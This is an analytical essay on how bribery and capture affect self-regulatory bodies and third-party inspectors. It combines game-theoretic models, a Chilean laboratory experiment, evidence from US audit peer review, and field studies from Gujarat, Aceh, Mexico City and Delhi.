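This gives misconduct of about 0.13. If the body takes bribes, the bribe will lie between 0.5 and 1. Misconduct is about 0.16 at the bottom of that range, 0.12 if the two sides split the gain evenly, and 0.10 at the top. Bribery increases misconduct when the bribe, β, is less than the square root of R × T, which is about 0.71 here. In this example, an even split always leads to less misconduct than honesty does, because it sets the bribe at the average of R and T, which is larger than the square root of their product when R and T differ. Other detection functions could give a different threshold.

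### A body that sets its vigilance in advance

So far the body and the member have chosen at the same time. If the body can commit first, for instance by fixing its annual budget, it will take into account how members react. A corrupt body then has a reason to be less vigilant, because vigilance deters the misconduct that brings in bribes.

In the worked example with a bribe of 1, the body chooses a vigilance of 1. Up to that level, the member commits the maximum misconduct, so more vigilance catches more of it. Above that level, the member commits less and the body's income falls. The body catches a quarter of the misconduct and earns 0.249, about ten times what it earned when it couldn't commit to a level of vigilance. Misconduct stays at 0.5, so customers are no better off than they would be without the body.

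Núñez and colleagues find that if total detection doesn't rise with vigilance, a body that commits in advance chooses no vigilance at all. Their model has no upper limit on misconduct, so even the first increase in vigilance deters some misconduct, and every increase reduces the body's income. The example differs because it limits misconduct to 0.5. As that limit rises, the vigilance the body chooses falls towards zero. It would be 0.25 with a limit of 1 and about 0.06 with a limit of 2.

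In the 2003 model, a body with no vigilance can still collect bribes if misconduct comes to light on its own. An honest body would impose the full penalty in those cases, while a corrupt one charges only β. Members therefore commit more misconduct than they would under an honest body that is equally inactive.

Private law enforcers who lawfully keep what they collect have a similar problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, which studies enforcers paid by the number of offences they detect, builds on Polinsky's earlier argument that such enforcers may not monitor intensively because strong deterrence would reduce their revenue. Any reward for each discovery, whether or not it is a bribe, gives an enforcer a reason to let some offenders continue.

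The body earns more by looking less only if it can commit not to add inspectors later. Once the member in the example has chosen misconduct of 0.5, the body would gain by breaking that commitment, because a vigilance of 16 would find the misconduct for certain and raise its income to 0.984. Members who expected this would cheat less, and the two sides would return to the outcome with misconduct of 0.1. Núñez and colleagues expect a body to make the commitment if it can, because it earns more that way, but they don't model how. They note that technical and institutional obstacles may make it impossible.

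Members would also support the commitment, since in the example it raises their gain after bribes from 0.05 to 0.25. An outsider would struggle to tell such a small inspection budget from ordinary thrift.

### What each paper compares

The 2003 paper compares a bribed body with an honest one. Núñez's 2007 article, *Can self regulation work?*, finds more vigilance and less fraud under a bribed body than with no self-regulation, so the two results are compatible.

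The 2007 finding concerns industries in which an honest body would gain from exposing its members. Núñez and colleagues also find that the body exercises some vigilance in these industries, even when it commits in advance, provided the cost is low enough. More vigilance leads to more discoveries there, which gives a body that profits from discoveries a reason to be vigilant.

Núñez and colleagues regard such industries as uncommon. Bribery matters more in the others, where an honest body has no reason to inspect. A body that takes bribes and can't commit in advance does inspect, and in the worked example misconduct falls from 0.5 to 0.1. But they don't claim in the 2003 paper that this extra vigilance leaves less misconduct than honesty would. An honest but inactive body may still punish misconduct that surfaces by chance, and the prospect of paying a bribe instead weakens that threat.

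According to the abstract, the more likely equilibrium has more misconduct than there would be if bribery were impossible. The analysis firmly establishes this increase when the body commits in advance and its vigilance doesn't raise detection, and when the bribe is close to R. Otherwise, the possibility of bribery could raise or lower misconduct. Whether the abstract is right about the more likely outcome depends on how often real bodies can commit in advance, which can't be determined from the model.

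### A bribe as a fine

If a bribe is as large as the penalty, the member loses the same amount either way, and only the recipient changes. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes letting private enforcers keep the fines they collect, which would make r equal f in the formula above. An enforcer who receives the whole fine for reporting an offender can't gain by accepting a smaller bribe, and the offender has no reason to offer a larger one.

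When the bribe is smaller than the fine, raising the fine can restore deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the ideal fine is $100, but offenders pay a $50 bribe instead. If the government doubled the fine to $200, the bribe would rise to $100, and offenders would pay the intended amount. However, the fine may already be as high as offenders can pay, and a higher fine would overpunish people who cannot or will not bribe anyone.

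A bribe also lacks some benefits that a public penalty has beyond the loss it imposes on the member. Customers never learn which member cheated, so they can't avoid that member. The member stays in the profession, whereas Chaserant and Harnay's more favourable result depended on the profession expelling every cheat it caught. Customers also don't get any compensation that the penalty would have included.

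In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied how to pay a corruptible inspector who monitors pollution from a factory. They concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate the inspector and that society should eliminate it. They also found that raising the penalty for corruption may increase pollution.

The worked example suggests how that could happen. If the body expects to lose 0.5 in penalties for every bribe of 1, it still accepts bribes but keeps only half of each on average. It therefore inspects less, and misconduct rises from 0.10 to about 0.13. If the expected penalty were larger than the bribe, the body would stop taking bribes. It would then have no reason to inspect, because exposing misconduct harms its reputation, and misconduct would return to 0.5.

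Mookherjee and Png can recommend eliminating bribery because someone in their model sets the inspector's pay and can reward monitoring in another way. A self-regulatory body usually gets its money from the firms it monitors. Ending bribery would be worthwhile in itself, but unless the body had another reason to monitor, members could be freer to cheat than before.

The argument that bribes motivate vigilance also holds only if the same party pays for the inspections and receives the bribes. Núñez and colleagues treat the body as a single decision-maker, so this condition is met automatically. If individual inspectors keep the bribes, they have a reason to look hard, but the body that funds them doesn't gain, so it may give them few resources. The inspectors may also focus on the members who can pay most.

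### When deals leak or fall apart

Núñez and colleagues assume that customers never find out about a bribe. Polinsky and Shavell allow for discovery, and find that the two sides will make a deal only if:

q(F₁ + F₂) < f − r

Here q is the chance that someone discovers the bribe, F₁ and F₂ are the resulting penalties for the offender and the enforcer, and f − r is what the two sides save by not reporting the offence. The less likely discovery is, the larger the penalties must be to prevent the deal. If the chance of discovery is one in twenty, they must total at least 20 times the saving. A self-regulatory body that depends on public trust might well lose that much in a scandal, but a body with little reputation would not.

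Even when the risk of discovery doesn't prevent bribery, it makes bribes more expensive, because the offender has to compensate the enforcer for the risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, the best policy includes a 10% chance of discovering a bribe, a $10,000 fine for each side and a $638 reward for reporting offenders. The bribe then rises from $7,000 to $7,546. The larger bribe, a slightly higher chance of catching offenders and an end to extortion together raise the gain needed to make an offence worthwhile from $539 to $935. With honest enforcers that figure would be $1,100, so the policy restores most of the lost deterrence even though every caught offender still pays a bribe.

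Núñez and colleagues cite Watergate and the collapse of Enron as cases in which third parties, rather than the responsible body, uncovered wrongdoing. They regard the abundance of such cases as evidence that corrupt deals exist. This evidence is weak, because outsiders would also uncover scandals that a body had missed through incompetence or, as Núñez and colleagues acknowledge, had hidden without payment to protect its own name. They leave to later research the question of what happens when a second regulator might expose what the first conceals.

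A corrupt deal also needs trust, because neither side can ask a court to enforce it. Núñez and colleagues assume that both sides keep their word, but acknowledge that in a single encounter they might not. Polinsky and Shavell describe an inspector who finds a health violation at a restaurant, takes money to keep quiet, and then threatens to report the violation unless the owner pays again. An owner who foresaw this wouldn't pay the first time. The owner could also demand the money back by threatening to reveal the bribe.

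The two sides can get around these problems. The inspector can hand over the evidence or avoid collecting it, and both sides can keep no record of the payment. An inspector who hopes for more bribes will also want a reputation for keeping their side of the deal. This incentive seems particularly strong for a self-regulatory body, which deals with the same members year after year. If the bribe takes the form of continued fees or membership, the member can withdraw it as soon as the body breaks its promise. So the assumption that both sides keep their word is probably safer for a trade association than for a traffic officer who will never see the driver again.

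Governments could try to make these deals harder to trust. *Deterrence and constrained enforcement* contrasts two ways of deterring bribery. The first relies on heavy penalties and a high risk of detection, perhaps with leniency for people who report their own bribes. The second tries to increase the risk that one party will cheat the other, and can involve a low risk of detection and letting offenders keep their gains. Under the second, an official who took a bribe upfront would face only mild punishment, and so would be tempted to take the money and do nothing in return. This approach would be harder to use on a self-regulatory body, because it has a long relationship with its members and would lose future payments by cheating them.

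### False accusations

Núñez and colleagues assume that nobody can frame an innocent member. They call this assumption plausible but not very general, and they leave open what would happen without it. The assumption matters because an enforcer who can invent evidence can demand money from innocent people by threatening to frame them, which Polinsky and Shavell call extortion.

In the example, bribery and extortion together reduce deterrence from $1,100 to $539. Bribery alone would reduce it to $770. The remaining $231, more than two-fifths of the loss, is the average amount innocent people pay in extortion.

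The threat to frame someone is credible only if the enforcer would gain by carrying it out. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, that requires the reward for reporting an offender to be larger than a threshold:

r > qF/(1 − q)

where q is now the chance that the authorities discover the framing and F is the fine for it. With a 6% chance of discovery and a $10,000 fine, the threshold is about $638. In the same example, it would take a reward of $8,000 to stop bribery. A reward high enough to keep enforcers from taking bribes would therefore give them a reason to threaten innocent people. In a variant where bribery is the more serious problem, the best reward is $9,600. It eliminates bribes, but an innocent person whom an enforcer threatens to frame pays $9,386.

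Punishing extortion may not help, because an enforcer deterred from accepting the payment may frame the innocent person instead and collect the reward. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state shouldn't punish extortion in their basic model, though they note that punishment could be useful if framing someone takes effort or if some enforcers are bluffing.

For a self-regulatory body, the reputation gain takes the place of the reward. If exposing misconduct damages the body's reputation, it gains nothing from a false accusation, and members can ignore its threat to make one. If customers admire bodies that expose cheats, an honest body has a reason to expose real misconduct, but a dishonest one could also profit by accusing an innocent member, so its threat becomes believable.

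## Does the public reward a body for exposing its members?

We can't tell from Núñez's models whether R, the reputation gain from exposing a member, is positive in practice, because that depends on what people conclude when they hear of an exposure. Lima and Núñez studied this question with students in Chile. Accounting researchers have looked at a real case, in which American audit firms reviewed one another and published the results.

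### The laboratory game

Lima and Núñez ran 17 sessions at the University of Chile with 12 undergraduates each, 204 in all. In every round, six students played self-regulatory bodies, each paired with one of six students playing members of the public. Most sessions lasted 42 rounds, which gave 4,212 pairings in total. Students kept the same role for six rounds, with a new partner each round, and then the experimenters reassigned the roles.

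At the start of a round, each student playing a body received a card showing whether the body was strict or lax and whether it had found members giving poor service. If it had, the student could expose them by ticking a box. The public saw only the box, so an empty one could mean that the body had found nothing or that it was covering up what it had found. The public then judged the body strict or lax, or said it was not sure.

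In some sessions, the experimenters gave the strict body a 0.8 chance of finding poor service and the lax body a 0.2 chance. In others they reversed the chances, since a lax body could find more poor service if its members cheated much more. They told some groups the chances from the start, and told others only that both kinds of body sometimes found poor service and that one might find it more often.

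A member of the public won a prize for judging the body correctly and nothing for judging it wrongly. The body won an equal prize if the public judged it strict, whether or not it was, and nothing if the public judged it lax. If the public answered "not sure", each got a lottery worth half the prize on average. The prize was 2,400 Chilean pesos (about US$6), or 2,600 pesos where the chances were secret. One round in every six, picked at random, counted for payment.

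The students playing self-regulatory bodies saw what the public thought of them, but the students playing the public never learned whether their judgments were right. Lima and Núñez withheld this feedback because they were modelling a credence good, whose quality customers can't judge even after buying it. With feedback, the students could have learned over many rounds what an exposure usually meant, a chance real customers don't get.

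### The predicted reward

Suppose that the strict body finds more and that every body exposes what it finds. The formulas from the 2001 model then give:

bₑ = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

bₙ = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2

R = (0.8 − 0.2)W = +0.6W

This is more than three times the reward in the earlier example, where the detection rates were 0.10 and 0.05. If the lax body finds more, the same calculation gives a reward of −0.6W, so a body should keep quiet. If the public already expects every body to stay silent, a body would lose about 0.3W by unexpectedly exposing a member, provided the public thought both kinds of body equally likely to do so.

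The incentive is stronger in the game than in these figures, because the students playing the public must name one kind of body rather than report a probability. If strict bodies find more misconduct and every body exposes what it finds, a student who follows Bayes' rule will answer "strict" after every exposure and "lax" after every silence, so exposure is worth the whole prize to the body.

### What the students did

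The table gives the results for the 11 sessions in which the instructions described an organisation whose members served the public. The last column, calculated from the public's answers, is the average amount a body gained or lost by exposing poor service instead of hiding it, counting "not sure" as half a prize.

| | Bodies that exposed what they found | Opinion after exposure (strict / lax) | Opinion after silence (strict / lax) | Average reward for exposing |
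|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances known, strict body finds more | 88% | 84% / 10% | 12% / 75% | +0.7W |
| Chances known, lax body finds more | 35% | 21% / 69% | 58% / 26% | −0.4W |
| Chances withheld, strict body finds more | 73% | 65% / 25% | 37% / 39% | +0.2W |
| Chances withheld, lax body finds more | 50% | 45% / 47% | 54% / 29% | −0.1W |

When students knew the chances, they behaved much as the theory predicts. Those playing the public took an exposure as a good sign when strict bodies found more misconduct, and as a bad sign when lax bodies found more. Most of those playing the bodies acted accordingly. This matters because the inference is not obvious and the students had no relevant background in game theory.

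The main surprise is that 35% of bodies exposed poor service when doing so hurt them. The rate didn't fall with practice: it was 29% in the first six rounds and 36% in the second half of the sessions. Lima and Núñez suggest that some students were experimenting or didn't follow the model's logic consistently. Some may also have preferred to be honest, since each exposure cost a student only about 40 US cents on average, given that one round in six counted toward pay.

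When students didn't know the chances, neither equilibrium had firm support, and the students had no shared idea of what an exposure meant. In the first six rounds, 75% of bodies exposed what they found, whichever kind of body was more likely to find it. After an exposure, half of the public answered "strict", but the share answering "lax" was not significantly smaller. The public didn't penalize bodies for staying silent either, and if anything judged silent ones generously.

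The students did learn something as the game went on, probably because they took turns playing both kinds of body and could see how often each found poor service. When strict bodies found more of it, behaviour in the second half came fairly close to the equilibrium in which bodies expose their members. In that half, 78% of bodies exposed members, and 69% of the public took this as a sign of strictness. When lax bodies found more poor service, about half were still exposing members. Lima and Núñez suggest that students may find it more natural for a strict body to find more, and so learn that case more easily.

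In the other six sessions, the experimenters removed any mention of self-regulation and had students draw red and white balls from a bowl. The results were similar when students knew the chances. When they didn't, bodies exposed about half the time in both conditions, and the public's answers after an exposure were split almost evenly. So the 73% in the table may partly reflect what students already thought about organisations that admit to poor service. Each of these figures comes from only two or three sessions, so the difference could also be due to chance.

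Lima and Núñez conclude that reputation gives real bodies only a weak and ambiguous reason to expose their members, since real customers don't know the detection rates. If lax bodies in an industry find more than strict ones, the last row of the table applies, and there a body did slightly better by keeping quiet. The experimenters also made the signal unusually clear by setting the chances as far apart as 0.8 and 0.2, and they expect learning to take longer with a smaller gap.

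The game left out most of what makes self-regulation difficult. It had no members who could cheat less under a strict body or bribe one that had caught them. Vigilance was fixed, so we can't tell whether anyone would have looked harder for misconduct to gain a good reputation. The players were undergraduates who earned about US$26 for less than two hours, not officials with careers and an industry to protect. They also had a cash incentive to think carefully about what an exposure meant, whereas many real customers may never hear of one.

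### When auditors reviewed auditors

To test this properly, researchers need a self-regulator that publishes its findings and customers whose reactions they can count, and American accounting had both. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association, required firms that audited public companies to be reviewed by other auditors every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, checked a sample of the firm's working papers and issued an opinion, which the AICPA made public. The opinion could be clean, "unmodified" but with significant weaknesses listed, "modified" if the weaknesses were serious, or "adverse" if they were very serious.

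Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 of these opinions from 1997 to 2003 and counted the public-company clients each firm won and lost over the next 12 months. They left out cases where the auditor resigned, because careful auditors often drop risky clients.

| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
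|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

The pattern remained after Hilary and Lennox allowed for the firm's size, pending lawsuits and earlier changes in its clients. The opinions had no significant link with client gains and losses in the 12 months before publication, which suggests that clients didn't already know which firms were poor. Clients also reacted to weaknesses that they couldn't have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls, and not to those they could have seen. This second test is less persuasive, because the researchers sorted the weaknesses by their own judgement and put only 160 of the 1,125 in the visible group.

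The clients seem to have been right to take notice of review findings. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, compared the findings with malpractice claims against accounting firms in an insurance company's files. The findings helped predict which firms would face negligence claims, and were also associated with other signs of risky practice. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, add that those signs included overworked staff and risky clients.

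Surveys, however, suggest that most clients did not read the reviews. In *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, Löhlein (2016) examined 47 studies of audit regulation and concluded that outsiders mostly ignored the reports once reviews became compulsory. In one survey, over 90% of accounting firms doubted that their clients were interested. In another, by Woodlock and Claypool (2001), 28% of company audit committees had looked at the opinions before choosing an auditor. These results may be compatible with Hilary and Lennox's, since a minority of attentive clients could produce the modest shifts they found. Three-quarters of the firms in their sample had no net change in clients.

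These studies measure how clients rewarded or punished the firm under review, whereas R is what the body itself gains. An audit firm that lost clients after a bad review suffered an extra penalty, which should deter poor work, but its clients may have moved to another member of the same association. The AICPA also published the opinions routinely, so it didn't have to decide whether each exposure was worthwhile. Any temptation to hide a problem fell on the reviewers, who decided what to write.

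The AICPA's reputation suffered even though more than half of the published opinions disclosed a weakness. In 2002 the Public Oversight Board, which monitored the scheme, reported that many people summed it up as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

Some evidence supported the critics. Reviewers gave modified or adverse opinions to only 4% of firms. A firm could choose its own reviewer, and in 914 of the 1,001 cases the reviewer was another audit firm. The AICPA banned reciprocal reviews, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches, but they did find that reviewers gave more favourable opinions to firms they didn't compete with. According to Lennox and Pittman, 18 of the 26 firms with a modified or adverse opinion had a different reviewer the next time, compared with 283 of the other 881. Firms could also work on the selected documents before the reviewer saw them, and almost half of those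 in a survey by Russell and Armitage (2006), cited by Löhlein, admitted doing so.

So the opinions were informative despite a bias towards leniency. A bad opinion from a reviewer the firm had picked may have been especially alarming, but that wouldn't help clients of poor firms that had found a more lenient reviewer.

### What replaced peer review

The peer review scheme stopped covering public-company audits after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen. In December 2001 another large firm, Deloitte & Touche, gave Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) responsible for inspecting firms that audit public companies. Peer review continued mainly for audits of private companies.

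Congress designed the new board to be harder for auditors to influence. It chooses its own inspectors, who can't be current employees of audit firms. Public companies pay for it through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. The old Public Oversight Board had depended on the AICPA for funding, and Lennox and Pittman note that the AICPA withdrew that funding during a dispute over the board's authority.

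The PCAOB seems to have consulted the old peer reviews and inspected firms with poor results first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12% of those it inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% of those it inspected in 2005 and none after that. Firms with such opinions were also more likely than others to leave the peer review scheme once the PCAOB began inspections.

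Greater independence didn't make the published findings more useful to clients. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports and found no significant effect on the number of clients that firms won or lost. They attribute this to the lack of an overall grade and to a law that keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Peer reviews had published both the grade and the criticisms, and clients had responded to those parts.

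Other researchers have found that clients do leave firms with poor PCAOB reports, and Löhlein considers the evidence mixed. Lawyers, however, seem to read the reports. Research by Lundstrom, which the University of Kansas described in *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), found that auditors faced more lawsuits when an inspection report had listed deficiencies in their work. The reports matter after something else has gone wrong, such as a client's bankruptcy, because they make a case against the auditor look stronger. An audit firm therefore has reason to fear a published finding even if its clients never read it, and would have the same reason to pay to keep it out of the report.

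## What do bribed or client-paid inspectors do to misconduct?

American audit firms could choose their own peer reviewers, and researchers had to use lost clients and lawsuits to infer how truthful the reviews were. Pollution reports are easier to check, because someone can measure the same chimney again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took such repeat measurements in a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The experiment provides the best field evidence on what happens when firms stop choosing and paying their inspectors.

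The inspectors in Gujarat and in the other studies below are individuals or small firms. The studies show how payments affect inspections, but these inspectors, unlike a self-regulatory body, have no industry reputation to protect.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

A scheme that the Gujarat High Court introduced in 1996 requires factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. In the part that the experiment covered, the factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

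The formal safeguards are strict. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't keep a client for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report. A factory that submits no audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Nevertheless, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The prices also suggested this. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

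The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Independent engineers also made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a similar system for auditors of AI companies.

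As a fourth change, the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy in the second year. The half whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of that year, the engineers re-measured pollution at factories in both groups:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
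| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have chosen figures just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) so that factories would pass without looking suspiciously good. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

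In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited both factories the researchers had assigned to them and factories that had hired them directly. These firms reported more pollution at the assigned factories, so the reform didn't work by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

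The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This is probably because the reform made discovery more likely for all the factories, but the Board imposed severe penalties mainly on the dirtiest ones. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

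Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to their clients. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit.

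The experiment compared captured auditors with more honest ones and had no group of factories without audits, so it can't show whether the ordinary audits deterred any pollution. They probably deterred little, because the Board considered them useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The study reports average fees rather than fees by level of pollution, so we don't know whether dirtier factories paid more. But a false report usually cost less than an honest audit would have. Unless factories also made undisclosed payments, cheating saved them money on the audit as well as on any penalty they avoided.

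### Does the bribe rise with the offence?

If a bribe is to work as a fine, a worse offence should cost more. Suppose that someone who commits misconduct x has a chance p(x) of being caught and would then pay a bribe of β(x). The expected payment is p(x)β(x), and it rises with misconduct at the rate:

p′β + pβ′

where a prime again marks a rate of change. In the earlier worked example the bribe was fixed, so β′ was zero, but it still deterred misconduct because worse offences were easier to detect. At a compulsory inspection, everyone gets checked. The chance p is then 1 whatever the offence, p′ is zero, and a bribe discourages a worse offence only if the bribe itself goes up. It discourages people from offending at all only if those who obey the rules pay less.

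The clearest evidence that bribes can rise with the offence comes from Indonesia. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009), surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh in 2005 and 2006. They recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff, who apparently took the surveyors for drivers' assistants. The payments averaged about US$40 a trip, more than the driver and his assistant earned.

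Officially, a truck more than 5% over the weight limit had to unload the excess, and its driver had to go to court to be fined. In the study, 84% of trucks were that heavy, but only 3% of them got a ticket. The other drivers paid a bribe. Bribes rose with weight at all four weigh stations, by an average of 36 US cents per extra ton, so they discouraged overloading slightly.

The effect was probably small. Carrying ten more tons added about $3.60 to a trip that cost about $325. Engineers estimate that road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight, so doubling the weight causes 16 times the damage. The official fine also rose more and more steeply with weight, while the bribe did not. Two-thirds of the trucks that weren't overweight paid something anyway, which reduced the reward for obeying the law.

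At one weigh station, drivers could pay a flat bribe that did not rise with the weight of the truck. Before leaving the city of Medan, a driver could buy a dated coupon from a criminal organisation for about $16.30, then hand it in at the station with another $5.50. Without a coupon, the driver of a truck 25 tons overweight would have paid about $36.50.

Olken and Barron come closest to comparing bribed inspectors with no inspectors, since without weigh stations an extra ton would have cost drivers nothing in bribes. But they had no road without weigh stations to compare with, so they couldn't measure whether the bribes made loads lighter. Even with the bribes, 42% of trucks were more than 50% over the weight limit.

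*Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015) estimated that 9.6% of car owners in Mexico City paid about US$20 to avoid an honest emissions test. The usual method was to test a cleaner "donor" car and record its results under the dirty car's registration.

In a 2012 draft, Oliva explains how to detect the use of donor cars from the test centres' own records. Two readings from one car tend to be more alike than readings from different cars, so a run of very similar results for supposedly different vehicles suggests that they all came from one donor car. Oliva found statistical evidence of this at 63 of the city's 80 centres in 2003. She then used the centres with the least evidence of cheating to estimate how often each kind of car would pass an honest test, and calculated the number of bribes from the excess passes at the other centres. The estimate, which covers older cars, is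 probably a little low because owners of dirty cars may have avoided the honest centres.

Her method assumes a single price for everyone, so it can't show whether owners of dirtier cars paid larger bribes. In 2002, undercover reporters took one car with illegal emissions to seven centres, and six passed it for tips of $5 to $40. Because the car was the same, the range reflects differences between centres, not cars.

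A flat $20 bribe still makes a dirty car more expensive to own than a clean one. But Oliva estimated that a tune-up cost the equivalent of about $37 per six-month test period, so for many owners the bribe was cheaper.

The draft also simulates what would happen if bribes were too expensive for anyone to pay. Only about 0.4% of owners would service their cars in response. Most would risk failing and take the test again, since every second attempt was free. If the city also charged for every attempt and doubled the fine for missing the test, about 4% would service their cars, but the extra costs to owners would be more than twice the estimated health benefits. Replacing captured testers with honest ones makes little difference in the simulation because even the honest test was a weak deterrent. These results come from a model of owners' choices, so they are less certain than measurements like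 those in Gujarat.

In Delhi, the size of a bribe had little relation to the offence. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 people who applied for driving licences between October 2004 and April 2005. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to be offered a cash bonus for getting a licence quickly, free driving lessons, or neither. Applicants paid agents, who bribed officials to let the applicants skip the driving test.

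People in the bonus group were more likely to pay and more likely to get a licence without being able to drive. In a separate exercise, Bertrand and colleagues asked agents for prices, which hardly depended on how well the customer could drive.

Officials failed applicants at a high rate whatever their ability, so good drivers also had a reason to pay, and the payment did little to encourage people to learn. Skill still had some value, since in the published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the group with free lessons was also more likely to get licences than the comparison group.

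All three groups dealt with the same corrupt offices, so the experiment doesn't directly compare corrupt testing with honest testing or with no testing. It does show that people could get a licence through an agent without proving they could drive. *The license to kill*, an opinion article in South First, gives a rough idea of what honest testing might change. When Kerala, another Indian state, briefly introduced genuine driving tests, the average pass rate fell from nearly 100% to 52%, and protests by driving schools led the government to relax some of the reforms. The new tests may have been harder as well as more honest, so the fall doesn't measure corruption alone.

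### When clients can choose among inspectors

In Núñez's models, a caught member can bargain with only one body, whereas a car owner in Mexico City could go to another test centre, where a technician might accept a smaller bribe. This competition would push the bribe down towards the cost of faking the result, which is why Oliva assumed a single price. In the earlier worked example, a smaller bribe led to more misconduct.

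Competition had a similar effect in Gujarat. Factories wanted clean reports at low prices, so auditors could win business by being lenient and save money by not taking samples. Auditors benefited when clients saw them as lenient, whereas the self-regulatory bodies in Núñez's models want a reputation among customers for strictness.

Some evidence from American vehicle testing points to the same problem. Oliva cites Hubbard (1998), who found that private inspectors in California passed cars at different rates from government inspectors, and argued that the private ones had an incentive to help customers pass. She also cites Wenzel (2000), who found higher pass rates at California's private centres than at government-owned centres in Arizona and attributed the difference to fraud. Oliva warns that other differences could explain such gaps. These studies also compare private inspectors with public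 ones, so they don't show whether private inspectors become more lenient when they have more competitors.

Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies can't easily explain the result.

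These findings count against the conjecture in *Both eyes open* that a market with many private regulators would make collusion harder. A firm that can choose its regulator needs to win over only one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor with few competitors may have more reason to protect its reputation, but they think recent American experience shows that this incentive isn't enough without government oversight. They also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, so competition doesn't reward only leniency.

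*Emission Control* (2012), a World Bank note that seems to date from 2001, praised Mexico City's use of private inspection centres that only tested cars, and said the programme was operating well after earlier evasion. Oliva's evidence of widespread cheating comes from 2003. Corruption at the centres was still a problem in 2016, when the government announced new rules against it. The announcement came three months after the area's first air quality alert in 13 years, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016).

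Adding inspectors has a different effect when people must satisfy all of them. Truck drivers in Aceh had to pass every checkpoint on the road, so they couldn't choose a cheaper one. During the study, the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from the province under a peace agreement, and many checkpoints closed. Officers farther along the road, in the neighbouring province, then charged more. Olken and Barron estimate that closing 80% of the checkpoints reduced total checkpoint payments by only 51%.

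The total cost of bribes can therefore rise when a firm must pass several inspectors in a row, while letting the firm choose among inspectors makes bribes cheaper. But higher bribes deter misconduct only if breaking the rules means paying more. Officers at the Aceh checkpoints mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments. The payments made trucking more expensive whether or not truckers broke the rules.

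### Can these bribes work as fines?

The field evidence gives little reason to expect bribes to be as large as the penalties they replace. In Mexico City, the bribe was about a quarter of the $79 minimum fine for missing the test. At the weigh stations, drivers paid a few dollars to avoid unloading their cargo and going to court. In Aceh and Delhi, people who had done nothing wrong often paid too, which weakened deterrence further. Deterrence depends on how much more the guilty pay than the innocent, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of extortion.

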